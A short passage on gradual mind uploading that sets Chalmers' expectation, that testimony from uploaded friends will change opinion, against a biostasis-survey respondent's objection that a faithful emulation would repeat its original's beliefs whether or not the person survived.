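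Chalmers expects opinion to shift if gradual uploading becomes common, because people will hear uploaded friends and relatives say they are still here. A respondent to the biostasis survey saw a problem with relying on such reports. A faithful emulation of an uploading enthusiast would be enthusiastic too, and a faithful emulation of a sceptic would probably be upset to learn what it was. Each would repeat what the original person believed, whether or not that person had survived.
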